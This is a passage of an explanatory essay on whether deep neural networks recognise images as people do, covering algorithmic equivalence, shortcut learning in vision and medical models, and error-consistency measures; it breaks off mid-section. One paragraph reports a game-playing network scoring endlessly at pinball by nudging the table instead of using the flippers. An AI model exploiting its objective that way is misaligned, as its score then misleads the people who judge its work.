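# Do machines recognise things the way people do? The research agenda and its case for reliable AI

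## What would it mean for a machine to recognise things as people do?

A deep neural network (DNN) is a trained system with many layers that turns an image into numbers, called internal activations, and then into an answer. Companies use DNNs in face recognition and self-driving cars, and on ordinary photographs the answers mostly agree with what people say. For example, a person and a DNN shown a photograph of a horse will very likely both answer "horse".

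To recognise the horse in the same way, the person and the network would also have to use the same features and combine them in the same way. The person perhaps used the long head and the mane, while the network may have used the texture of the coat or the field behind the animal. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) adds another possibility, that the network used a watermark found only on the horse pictures in the image database. Even if both used the head and the mane, they may have combined them differently.

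One research agenda is to tell these cases apart. Philippe Schyns and colleagues at the University of Glasgow set it out most explicitly in 2022. They call a full match algorithmic equivalence, meaning that two systems reach the same answers by processing the same stimulus features (properties of the image, such as the width of a nose or the texture of fur) through the same steps. Advocates of the agenda say that reliable AI depends on knowing whether such a match exists.

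### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The convolutional neural network (CNN), the type of DNN most common in this research, processes the grid with filters, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and then repeats this across the rest of the image.

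A three-by-three filter with −1 all down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right detects one sort of vertical edge in a grey-scale image where 0 is black and 1 is white. The weighted sum is −3 + 3 = 0 over a plain white patch, and 3 over a patch that is black except for a white right-hand column. It is −3 over the mirror image of that patch, but the next operation, rectification, replaces every negative number with zero. The output is therefore high only where the picture goes from dark to light, left to right.

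Each filter's outputs from all positions form a feature map. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map, which shrinks the map and makes the exact position of an edge matter less. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges. Later layers respond to parts of objects, and still later ones to things like whole faces. The last layer has one unit for each category the network can assign, and the unit with the highest value determines the label.

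Software sets the network's weights automatically. In the standard form of training, it feeds the network a labelled picture, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large number of pictures. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, dates the first major demonstration to 1989, when a small CNN learned to classify handwritten digits. The method became popular in 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer network, far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. Because the training procedure corrects only wrong labels, it doesn't favour a head and a mane over any other cue that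 happens to yield the right label.

Vision transformers are now an alternative to CNNs. They split an image into patches and update the numbers representing each patch using those for all the others. Many are trained without labels. Meta's *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) used a family of these networks, DINOv3, to investigate why trained models come to resemble the brain, because the reasons remained "poorly understood".

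### From the eye to a name

Human vision also works in stages. The retina samples the scene finely at the centre of gaze and coarsely towards the edges, according to *The importance of visual features in generic vs. specialized object recognition*. Its signals travel through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head, then through areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Neuroscientists call the route from V1 to IT the ventral stream. According to *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape*, neurons along this route respond most strongly to increasingly complex stimuli, from short oriented lines in V1 to whole objects or faces near the far end, where the neurons also tolerate changes in an object's position and size.

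People recognise things quickly. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* describes experiments by Simon Thorpe and colleagues in which people reported an animal in a natural scene as early as 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Eye movements towards the correct picture can start after 100 to 120 milliseconds. Several researchers have concluded that a single forward sweep through the ventral stream may be enough for basic recognition. If so, the brain looks rather like a CNN.

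CNNs resemble the visual system partly because engineers based their design on it. In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple" cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to a bar at one orientation in one place, and "complex" cells that prefer an orientation but respond to the bar at several nearby places. They concluded that a complex cell probably gathers input from several simple cells. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a computer model of this arrangement, the Neocognitron, which alternated layers of the two cell types. The filtering and pooling in modern CNNs descend from it. Lindsay rightly concludes that these built-in parallels cannot count as evidence that a network computes as the visual system does. That evidence has to come from similarities that nobody built in.

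Brains and CNNs are also built differently. Signals in the brain travel backwards and sideways as well as forwards, while those in a standard CNN travel only forwards. Lindsay therefore treats such networks as models of the very first stages of seeing, and recommends comparing them with people who see the picture only briefly. People also move their eyes, and each half of the brain initially receives the opposite half of the scene. Whether these differences matter depends on what kind of sameness one is looking for.

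### Which level has to match

The field still discusses this question using vocabulary from David Marr, a British neuroscientist who died in 1980. In its familiar form, it has three levels. The computational level is the goal, meaning what a system works out and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure and the representations it operates on. The implementation level is the physical machinery. For example, one child might find 17 × 6 by adding 17 six times, while another adds 10 × 6 and 7 × 6. They have the same goal and both get 102, but they use different algorithms, and either algorithm could run on paper or on a chip.

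An earlier version, in Marr and Poggio's 1976 paper *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, with a separate level between algorithm and hardware for the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed. They also wrote that the choice of algorithm depends on the problem and on the mechanisms available, which bears directly on the horse. Brains and graphics chips offer very different mechanisms, so there is no reason to assume that two systems with the same problem will use the same procedure.

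The Glasgow agenda is about the algorithmic level. It does not require a machine with neurons, let alone a copy of the brain down to the electrical spikes and the molecules, which Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) call a replica model in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*. A shared goal is not enough either. In slides for CBMM, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher describes the goal as the same "by definition" for brains and AI systems that solve the same problem, but calls similarity of algorithm "A Really Awesome Empirical Question!"

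The goal may not be the same by definition, though. Daube and colleagues also start from Marr, but at the computational level they include in the goal the specific information that a system seeks in order to do the task. On that reading, a network that labels horses by the background and a person who labels them by the animal already differ at the computational level, even though they have the same job. This reading seems more useful because it explains why the Glasgow researchers insist on settling which information each system uses before anyone compares procedures.

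The lower boundary, between algorithm and implementation, is blurred too. Kanwisher classes comparisons between the internal representations of networks and brains as algorithmic. *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* classes much the same comparisons, of network layers with brain areas, as implementation. Daube and colleagues combine the two into an "algorithmic-implementation" level. So when someone claims a match "at the algorithmic level", it is worth checking what they measured.

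### Three senses of "feature"

Much confusion in this literature comes from the word "feature". A *stimulus feature* is a property of the image, such as the length of a horse's mane, and it exists whether or not anyone uses it.

A *functional feature* is a stimulus feature that changes the answer a person or a machine gives. If lengthening the mane in a picture makes an observer more likely to say "horse", mane length is functional for that observer in that task. A feature may be functional for a person but not for a network, or for one person but not another. In the Glasgow group's face experiment, the shape of a face, but not its texture, predicted how people rated its likeness to a colleague.

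A *model feature* is a pattern of activation inside a DNN that responds to some visual content, like the high outputs of the edge filter above. It is part of the network, not the picture. A unit in the middle layers might respond strongly to manes, yet the network might give the same label with that unit switched off or with the mane painted out. So finding a mane detector in a network does not show that the network recognises horses by their manes.

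### Two lines of work behind the agenda

The habit of asking which features are functional comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of how measured changes in a stimulus alter what people perceive. Psychophysicists have long preferred stimuli they can control, and some build them with generative models, programs that make images from known and separately adjustable properties. Daube and colleagues trace that practice to a theory of "recognition by synthesis", which holds that a perceiver recognises a thing by working out how its image could have arisen. They trace the theory, in turn, to Noam Chomsky's generative grammars.

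The Glasgow group applied the same thinking to the brain well before its 2022 article. In *Tracing the Flow of Perceptual Features in an Algorithmic Brain Network*, Ince, van Rijsbergen and colleagues (2015) showed people a picture that can be seen in two ways. They used the observers' brain activity to reconstruct which features of the picture the parts of a brain network coded and passed to one another for each perception. In each observer, they found a hub towards the back and side of the brain where the features behind both perceptions converged. They presented this as a step towards a "brain algorithmics".

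The other line of work uses DNNs as models of the brain. It accelerated from 2014, when researchers found that activations in object-recognition networks predicted the activity of neurons in V4 and IT better than any earlier model had. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) gave this work its name. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, calls such networks the state of the art in brain modelling, "at least for reproducing outward behavior".

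Researchers have long disputed how much a network's success at predicting human data shows about its likeness to human vision. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object that a network may predict the data well and still have little in common with biological vision. Lindsay and Kriegeskorte reply that networks, unlike psychological theories, perform the visual task and yield a testable prediction for any image, so researchers can learn what to fix when a particular model fails. Both positions nonetheless require tests strict enough for a model to fail. The dispute was still unsettled in March 2026, when York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* asked whether current AI works like a primate brain, prompted by a study that found mismatches.

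### The three degrees of equivalence

Schyns, Lukas Snoek and Christoph Daube published their proposal in October 2022 as an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, titled *Degrees of algorithmic equivalence between the brain and its DNN models*. It sets out a series of increasingly demanding tests. Each degree of equivalence includes the one below it and has its own benchmark, meaning what researchers must show before they may claim it.

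The first degree is giving the **same responses** as people, which is what researchers currently test. They give people and a DNN the same photographs and check how well the network's outputs predict the human responses, which may be spoken labels, button presses or brain activity. The weakness of this method is that a real photograph of a horse shows the mane, long head, hooves and grass together. The caption to the article's main figure, reprinted in Medical Xpress' *Deep neural networks have become increasingly powerful in everyday real-world applications* (2022), describes such images as an experimental "black box". Suppose one observer answers "horse" to manes and another to long heads. They will agree almost perfectly on a thousand ordinary horse pictures, and no amount of further agreement on similar pictures will reveal the difference.

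**Same stimulus features.** For the second degree, the experimenter makes the images with a generative stimulus model instead of using found photographs. F is the list of properties the program can adjust, and G(F) is the picture it makes from them. A person's response is H(G(F)) and the machine's is M(G(F)). Because the experimenter sets F, they can work out which of its entries drive H and which drive M. For example, a picture of a long-headed horse with no mane would distinguish an observer that relies on the head from one that relies on the mane.

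The comparison splits the responses into four parts. Imagine a program that can vary a horse's legs, mane and coat, and nothing else.

- Person and machine both change their answers, in the same way, when the legs get shorter. Here the same controlled feature accounts for both responses, and this is the part that counts towards equivalence.
- The person's answer changes with the mane and the machine's does not. The model has missed something that people use.
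- The machine's answer changes with the pattern of the coat and the person's does not. The model uses something that people ignore.
- Person and machine agree, but neither legs nor mane nor coat explains why. Perhaps both respond to the way the animal holds its head, which the program cannot vary.

Schyns and his co-authors rightly call that last remainder crucial. It would have counted as success at the first degree, but at the second it is unexplained agreement and a sign that the experimenter should try another stimulus model with other properties. Equivalence of features therefore always holds relative to a particular F, and a claim that a network "uses the same features as people" is incomplete without a list of the features that the researchers varied.

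**Same algorithm.** Two systems can match perfectly at the second degree and still follow different procedures. For example, both might answer "horse" when, and only when, a picture has a mane and a long head. One looks for the mane first and examines the head only if it finds one. The other measures both at once, adds the measurements and compares the total with a threshold. They use the same features and give the same answer to every picture, but when there is no mane, only the second system processes the head. To show that a brain and a network use the same algorithm, researchers have to follow the features through the stages of the brain and the layers of the network, and show that similar computations process the same features on the way to the same response. The article treats this as the ultimate goal.

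The same inputs can lead to different computations, in practice as well as in principle. In *Different computations over the same inputs produce selective behavior*, Jaworska, Yan and colleagues (2022) asked people to apply three different rules to the same inputs: respond if both are present (AND), if at least one is (OR), or if exactly one is (XOR). They used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to follow the activity through four stages of computation. Because the rules call for different answers, the study does not show two algorithms producing identical behaviour, but it does suggest that researchers can study the steps of a computation in a living brain rather than only guess at them.

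The ladder puts features before procedures for a practical reason. Researchers who compare procedures first may unknowingly compare how a brain processes manes with how a network processes grass. Daube and colleagues therefore treat matching functional features as a precondition for comparing where, when and how the two systems process them.

Two difficulties remain even if one accepts the whole scheme. First, people differ. Daube and colleagues point out that two participants can behave similarly in a task while using different features, and for this kind of reason they fitted their models to each participant separately. "As people do" must therefore mean either as a particular person does or within the range of differences between people. Second, someone must decide which human traits a model should reproduce. Lonnqvist and colleagues think the answer is clear for crowding, in which an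 object becomes hard to recognise when others are close to it, because objects seldom appear alone and any recognition system must cope with that. They see no answer for visual illusions, because in most cases nobody knows whether an illusion is a useful part of human vision or an accident of it. They prefer to treat DNNs as a separate visual species and learn from the differences, which would make a failure of equivalence a finding rather than a defect.

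The stated aim of the 2022 article is to improve DNNs as models of cognition. For that purpose any mismatch is a fault, because a model of human vision is wrong if it works differently from human vision. Schyns made the further claim about reliable AI in the University of Glasgow's *Researchers propose a roadmap* (2022), where he said that researchers want models to use the same process as people "so we don't just have the illusion that the system is working". The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world* similarly warns that systems which behave like people may decide in entirely different ways, and that this affects how far people can trust them. But Schyns also said that technology must process information "like or better than humans" before anyone can fully rely on it. Those are two standards, since a machine that did better by using features people overlook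 would fail the test of equivalence.

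## Why should reliable AI depend on how a machine recognises things?

The Glasgow researchers link their agenda to reliable AI most plainly in press announcements. In the University of Glasgow's *Developing an AI that ‘thinks’ like humans* (2021), which publicised the group's face experiment, Schyns said a model built to recognise faces as people do has to use the same information from the face. Otherwise we may believe it works like a person, "but then find it gets things wrong in some new or untested circumstances". The university hoped the work would lead to dependable AI whose errors people can understand and predict. When it announced the three degrees of equivalence a year later, it again hoped for "more accurate and reliable AI technology".

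The scientific articles make more modest claims. The 2022 article aims at better models of cognition, and its abstract doesn't mention reliable technology. Daube and colleagues come closer in their 2021 paper on the face experiment. They warn that researchers generally don't know which features of real-world images a DNN uses, and that this leads to "unpredictable out-of-distribution generalizations", meaning unpredictable behaviour on images unlike those in training. This is a good reason to find out which features a machine uses, but not yet a reason to make it use human ones.

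### The argument in four steps

The reasoning behind the announcements is common well beyond Glasgow, and it goes like this:

1. In the training images, several cues go together with the right answer.
2. A test on more images from the same source produces a score, but the score does not show which cue the system uses.
3. When people put the system to use, the cues come apart.
4. A high test score is therefore not enough reason to rely on the system.

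A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training images but fails when conditions change. A distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the images the system is used on. According to *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues described shortcut learning as a pervasive failure of deep learning, in which models adopt rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail under distribution shift.

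For example, suppose a picture agency that mostly sells pictures of horses prints a small tag on its photographs. A test set contains 1,000 photographs of horses, 95% of them with the tag, and 1,000 photographs of other things, 5% of them with the tag. One system answers "horse" whenever it finds a tag. Another uses the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time, with or without a tag.

| Photographs in the test | Number | Tag rule right | Shape rule right |
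|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, tag | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Horse, no tag | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Something else, tag | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Something else, no tag | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,800 (90%) |

The tag rule wins. Anyone who chose between the two systems by their test scores would pick the one that cannot recognise a horse.

Now suppose that people use both systems on photographs from many sources, where half of the horses and half of the other things have a tag. The tag rule is right only on tagged horses and untagged other things, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The shape rule stays at 90%. If a fraction *p* of horse photographs and a fraction *q* of the others have the tag, and there are equal numbers of each, the tag rule's accuracy is ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2. It is less accurate than the shape rule when *p* − *q* is less than 0.8, and worse than tossing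 a coin when the tag is more common on the other photographs than on the horses.

Giving one system both cues would not help. The two rules disagree on 280 of the test photographs, and the tag is right on 190 of those. If the system gets only a yes or no from each cue, it does best on the test by always following the tag, which means ignoring the shape. Standard training corrects only wrong labels, so it pushes the system towards doing this.

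The table also shows that the second step needs a qualification. The tag rule failed on all 100 photographs where the tag was missing from a horse or present on something else, so the test did contain evidence against it. Scoring those photographs separately would have exposed the problem at once, but someone would have had to suspect the tag first. And if the tag had been on every horse and nothing else, there would have been no such photographs.

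The third step is a prediction about the world that is sometimes false. A camera bolted above a conveyor belt, with the same lamp and background every day, may never take a picture in which the cues no longer occur together. A test score may be enough there. The argument applies to systems that will be used in new places, with new equipment and new people.

### The horse tag

The horse tag is a real example. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two systems trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a DNN and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older image-recognition system that is not a deep network. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horses, cars and trains.

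The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a system's output score among the pixels of the picture. On the example pictures, the DNN's largest shares fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where there was a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Nobody had noticed, presumably because nobody had looked through all ten thousand photographs.

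A map of pixel shares only suggests what a classifier relies on, so the researchers also edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" response became much weaker, while the DNN's hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

Daube and colleagues use the story to illustrate what a DNN might do, but in the original the DNN was the system that relied on the horse itself. The DNN did use a different shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It accepts only square pictures, so the researchers' software padded the edges of the others, and on aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. The DNN had come to use the padding as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the maps for all 20 categories by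 eye, and found it only after software had sorted the maps into groups with similar patterns.

The same sorting showed that the Fisher vector classifier used several cues to label an image "horse". Some of its maps centred on a horse and rider, some on the tag, and some on hurdles and other riding equipment. The tag alone could not explain the high score, because if it was on a fifth of the horse images and no others, the formula above gives only 60%. I suspect that most real shortcuts are also one cue among several, which makes them harder to notice than the one in the invented example.

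Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans seemed to understand human language, but he was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. The tag has become a teaching example, and *Software for dataset-wide XAI* repeats the analysis to demonstrate newer tools. By itself, though, a case involving an old classifier and a 2007 photograph collection is weak evidence about current systems.

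### Safe zones that follow the instruments

Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, found shortcuts in a much more serious setting, keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder. Their model, a vision transformer, uses an image from the surgical camera to mark where it is safe to cut and where a cut would probably injure the patient.

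Experienced surgeons mostly hold their instruments and point the light where it is safe to cut, so the positions of the instruments and the light tend to indicate the right answer in the training pictures. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned to recognise safe areas by the anatomy or by the equipment.

To test the effect of the instruments, they found 23 short stretches of video in which almost nothing else moved. They picked pairs of frames with the instruments in different places and measured how far the model's markings overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap averaged 0.87, but it was 0.67 in the worst video. In some pairs, the predicted safe zone had grown because an instrument was there. To test the effect of the light, they brightened patches of still pictures. When the bright patch was inside the predicted safe zone, 5% of the pixels that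 the model had marked as dangerous switched to safe.

These figures compare the model's answers with each other, not with a surgeon's markings, so some of the switches may have corrected a mistake. But the anatomy hardly moved between paired frames, and brightening a picture doesn't move it at all, so wherever two answers differed, at least one was probably wrong.

The researchers then broke the link between equipment and safety by pasting pictures of instruments into the training images at random positions and brightening random patches. With two pasted instruments per image, the average overlap rose to 0.91 and the worst to 0.765. Pasting in black shapes the size of instruments had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come merely from covering parts of the picture. In a model trained with the random brightening, the share of dangerous pixels that switched to safe fell from 5% to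 1.5%.

Meanwhile, performance on the ordinary test barely changed, so the scores gave little sign of which model relied more on the equipment. This strongly supports the second step of the argument. The pictures came from 289 operations at 136 institutions in 37 countries, but surgeons everywhere hold their instruments where they mean to cut. As Protserov and colleagues point out, the bias would raise a model's score even on a test set from a different hospital.

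The researchers have not shown harm to patients. The danger should be greatest with less experienced surgeons, who may hold an instrument in the wrong place and so move the "safe" zone there. This is an inference from how the shortcut works, because the researchers had no recordings of such surgeons.

Chest X-rays provide an older and better-known example. A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the tube shows up on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier DNN that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The score is the chance that the system ranks a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The system did best on the patients who needed it least, because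 a doctor had already diagnosed and treated them.

In their own experiment, Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of MedCLIP, a newer medical model, and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. This isn't clear evidence of progress, because the two experiments used different models and set-ups. Scoring the awkward cases separately also requires correct drain labels, and these are unreliable. Software had labelled the images of patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers looked at five of those images, they found drains in three marked "no drain".

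The cue can also be biological. A group at the University of Warwick studied systems that predict the molecular properties of a cancer from microscope images. CLP, a laboratory trade publication, reports that the study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer, and that accurate models often relied on correlations between biological markers instead of isolating the marker in question. In the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning*, Fayyaz Minhas, who led the study, compares this to judging a restaurant by the length of its queue, which is informative but can mislead you about the food.

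### Does the machine have to work like a person?

The four steps don't mention people. To conclude that a machine should process images as people do, we must also assume that people use cues that stay reliable when conditions change, and that copying people is the best available way to make a machine use such cues. Without the second assumption, copying people is only one option among several.

Some evidence supports the idea that people use robust cues. Daube and colleagues cite tests in which DNNs trained on common photograph collections lost accuracy on everyday objects photographed from unusual angles, in ways that people did not. A person also would not call a Ferrari a horse because of a tag in the corner of the photograph.

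Another reason to copy people is that a machine restricted to the features they use could not take a shortcut they can't see. Networks can exploit imaging cues that are not obvious to humans, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025). Nobody will spot an invisible shortcut by looking through the training pictures. But the restriction would also stop the machine from using a genuine sign of disease that people can't see.

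The surgical study challenges the view that reliable AI must copy people, because Protserov and colleagues reduced the shortcuts without measuring how surgeons see. They did use human knowledge to decide which cues to break, since they knew that a cut's safety depends on anatomy and not on the scalpel's position, but this was knowledge of anatomy rather than of human vision.

Machines can be dependable without working like people. Computers multiply in binary, and nobody trusts them less for it. Face recognition is the usual example in vision. Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, note that networks trained for the task have surpassed human accuracy. If the aim is to identify faces correctly, it seems unreasonable to ask for a machine that is more human but less accurate.

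One reply is that "surpassed human accuracy" is a test score, so the four steps apply to it. Another is that these networks may be more like people than they seem. Strehle and Tong compared how people and a network chose which of two faces was more similar to a target face, when the alternatives differed from the target in shape or in surface texture. With all the faces seen from the front, people's choices favoured shape on 70.1% of trials and the network's on 60.4%, and their preferences were moderately correlated (0.51). But the experiment measured judgements of similarity, not whether a stronger preference for shape makes a network better at identifying people, so it doesn't show that the network is accurate *because* it resembles people.

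Lapuschkin and colleagues treat whether a machine works like a person and whether its strategy is sound as separate questions, which seems right. They also studied networks that play video games. One learned to win at Breakout by digging tunnels through the corners of the wall, an efficient strategy that human players use too. Another learned to score endlessly at pinball by nudging the table and ignoring the flippers. This works in the computer game, but a real pinball machine would tilt and end the turn. The strategy is therefore unsound outside the game, and would be even if every human player had thought of it.

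Human perception also has flaws that machines should not copy. Each eye has no receptors where the optic nerve leaves it, and the brain fills in the gap. More seriously, Protserov and colleagues cite research that attributes a significant share of surgical injuries and other adverse events to surgeons' errors of perception and decision-making. A model that saw exactly as surgeons do would make the same errors.

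How much this matters depends on the machine's job. Suppose a radiologist misses 10% of tumours and a machine checking the same scans does too. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of tumours get past both. If the machine works so much like the radiologist that it misses the same tumours, 10% get past both, and the machine finds none that the radiologist missed. A machine used as a second reader should therefore make different mistakes from the radiologist.

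The Glasgow hope for errors that people can "understand and predict" makes more sense when a person supervises the machine. A driver who knows that her car, like her, recognises things poorly in fog can take over when fog comes down. But people can also learn to predict errors they don't make themselves, such as a spell-checker's. So some likeness to people helps make a machine's errors predictable, but it isn't required.

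### Could more testing do the job?

Wide testing doesn't remove the need to know how a machine works, because there are too many combinations of conditions to test. Ten properties of a scene with five settings each give 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, and a street or an operating theatre has far more than ten properties. Daube and colleagues note that testing how far recognition generalises is hard because it requires modelling how the things themselves vary, as well as the responses. Testers must also think of a property before they can vary it, and I doubt that anybody would have listed the blue padding around an aeroplane.

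Using varied sources doesn't guarantee that the cues will separate either. They didn't in the surgical study, which drew on 136 institutions. Moving one cue while keeping everything else nearly unchanged exposed the shortcut. But that was also a test, and it didn't require looking inside the model. So the sceptic is partly right. Testing can reveal how a machine recognises things if the tests separate the cues, but adding more pictures of the same kind cannot.

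### Three versions of the claim

The claim that reliable AI depends on how a machine recognises things could mean that people should know the machine's process before they rely on it, that the process should match the human one, or that it should match the human one only where people do well.

The evidence on shortcuts best supports the demand to know how a machine recognises things. Much medical work already takes this approach. *Ensuring medical AI safety* uses interpretability methods, which try to explain a model's internal workings, to find and reduce shortcuts. For example, sticking plasters appear mostly beside harmless skin marks in training pictures, so a model may treat a plaster as a sign that a mark is harmless. Removing that shortcut does not require comparing the model with a dermatologist's visual system.

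However, it is hard to know what process a model uses. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) reports earlier work in which networks predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy. As with the mane detector, that alone doesn't prove that a model uses race to make a diagnosis.

It is also less clear how much of the process people need to know. For the horse tag, it was enough to learn that the tag changed the answer, without following the computation step by step. Two systems that gave the same answer to every possible picture would be equally reliable as recognisers, even if their steps differed. But nobody can try every possible picture, and knowing the steps may help to predict how a system will handle pictures that haven't been tested. Reliability is therefore a strong reason to establish which features a machine uses, but a weaker and more indirect reason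 to establish that it follows the same algorithm as a brain.

A general requirement that machines match people is too strong, because it would rule out machines that see better than we do and make human mistakes part of the specification. Schyns's phrase, "like or better than humans", already allows machines to outperform people. There may be other reasons to want a match. *Do deep neural networks have brain like representations*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that it might be much easier to map human values and intentions onto an AI whose representations overlap strongly with ours. That reason concerns getting a machine to pursue what people mean, and the horse tag example is not evidence for it.

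Matching people only where they do well is more plausible, but someone has to establish where that is. In medicine, a biopsy or a later diagnosis can often show whether the doctor was right. Researchers can then check the machine directly against the same result, so the doctor's way of seeing matters less. Comparing machines with people is most useful where such checks cover only a few of the conditions a machine will operate in, and people are known to cope with the others. Recognising pedestrians is probably one such case, because no test set includes every street in every kind of weather, but people manage in most of these conditions.

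## Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

A person and a deep neural network can both label a photograph correctly while using different features, so their mistakes are better evidence of which features they use than their accuracy is. If the person fails on horses in fog and the network fails on horses in photographs without a source tag, they probably relied on different features.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency. It measures how much two observers' errors overlap on the same images, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracies alone. They based it on David Green's argument in the 1960s that psychophysics should predict people's responses to individual stimuli as well as their average responses.

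### Counting shared mistakes

Two observers label the same pictures. They agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Some agreement is inevitable. If their accuracies are *p* and *q* and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on a fraction *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of the pictures. The measure compares this expected agreement with what the experimenter observes:

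error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means that the two always make mistakes on the same pictures, 0 means that their mistakes overlap only as much as chance would produce, and a negative value means that they overlap less than that. The formula is known in statistics as Cohen's kappa.

For example, if a person labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and a machine labels 80 correctly, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they actually agree on 80 pictures, their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.23.

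| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 15 |
| Person wrong | 5 | 5 |

The machine shares five of the person's ten mistakes, where chance would have produced two.

In the invented horse test, the tag rule was 95% accurate and the shape rule 90%, so their scores made them look similar. They agreed on 1,720 of the 2,000 photographs, or 86%. That is exactly the agreement expected from their accuracies alone, so their error consistency is 0.

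Unequal accuracies limit how high error consistency can be, a property that Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) examined in detail in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. In the example with 100 pictures, even if the machine shared all ten of the person's mistakes, agreement would be 0.90 and error consistency only 0.62. Error consistency is 0 whenever only one observer makes mistakes, and it is undefined when neither does, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

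When the person and the machine are equally accurate, we would expect a value of 0.23 if the machine copied the person's result, right or wrong, on 23% of the pictures and was right or wrong independently on the rest. Klein and colleagues advise experimenters to aim for an accuracy of about 75%, stay below 90%, and collect at least 1,000 trials from each observer.

### A gap between people and networks

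In 2017 and 2018, researchers compared people with networks on distorted pictures, mostly using overall measures such as accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues later took human answers from this line of work and compared them picture by picture with the answers of 16 CNNs. In the largest experiment, ten people each saw 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people then chose one of 16 categories.

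The average error consistency between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers, it was 0.068. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that led a benchmark for predicting brain activity at the time, was no more consistent with people (0.066), but its error consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.711. AlexNet, from 2012, was slightly more consistent with people than either of those networks, at 0.080.

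So these networks made mistakes like one another's and hardly at all like people's. The value of the second reader from the previous section depends on making different mistakes from the first. A second CNN, even one with a different design, would therefore be a poor check on a CNN, while a person would be a good one. The result is discouraging for the Glasgow hope that people will be able to predict a machine's errors, because you could have predicted almost nothing about which pictures ResNet-50 got wrong from the ones you got wrong yourself.

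Studies often published such numbers without margins of error. To check how reliable the numbers were, Klein and colleagues re-analysed a larger benchmark from 2021, in which 52 models and usually four to six people labelled pictures with 17 kinds of distortion. They repeatedly drew random samples from the recorded trials, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result each time to see how much it changed. In a simulation with 400 pictures and a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the benchmark.

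People's errors were still more like each other's than like the models', and this difference held up because the benchmark averages over many conditions. The ranking of the models was less certain, because every model's uncertainty interval overlapped with a neighbour's. Showing that one network makes slightly more human-like errors than another therefore requires more data than most experiments with people have provided.

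### Making the pictures equally hard for people

Distorted pictures produce many errors, but comparing different distortions fairly requires a common scale. A blur setting of 5, for example, can't be compared directly with a noise setting of 0.2. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, March 2026) proposed measuring each distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy.

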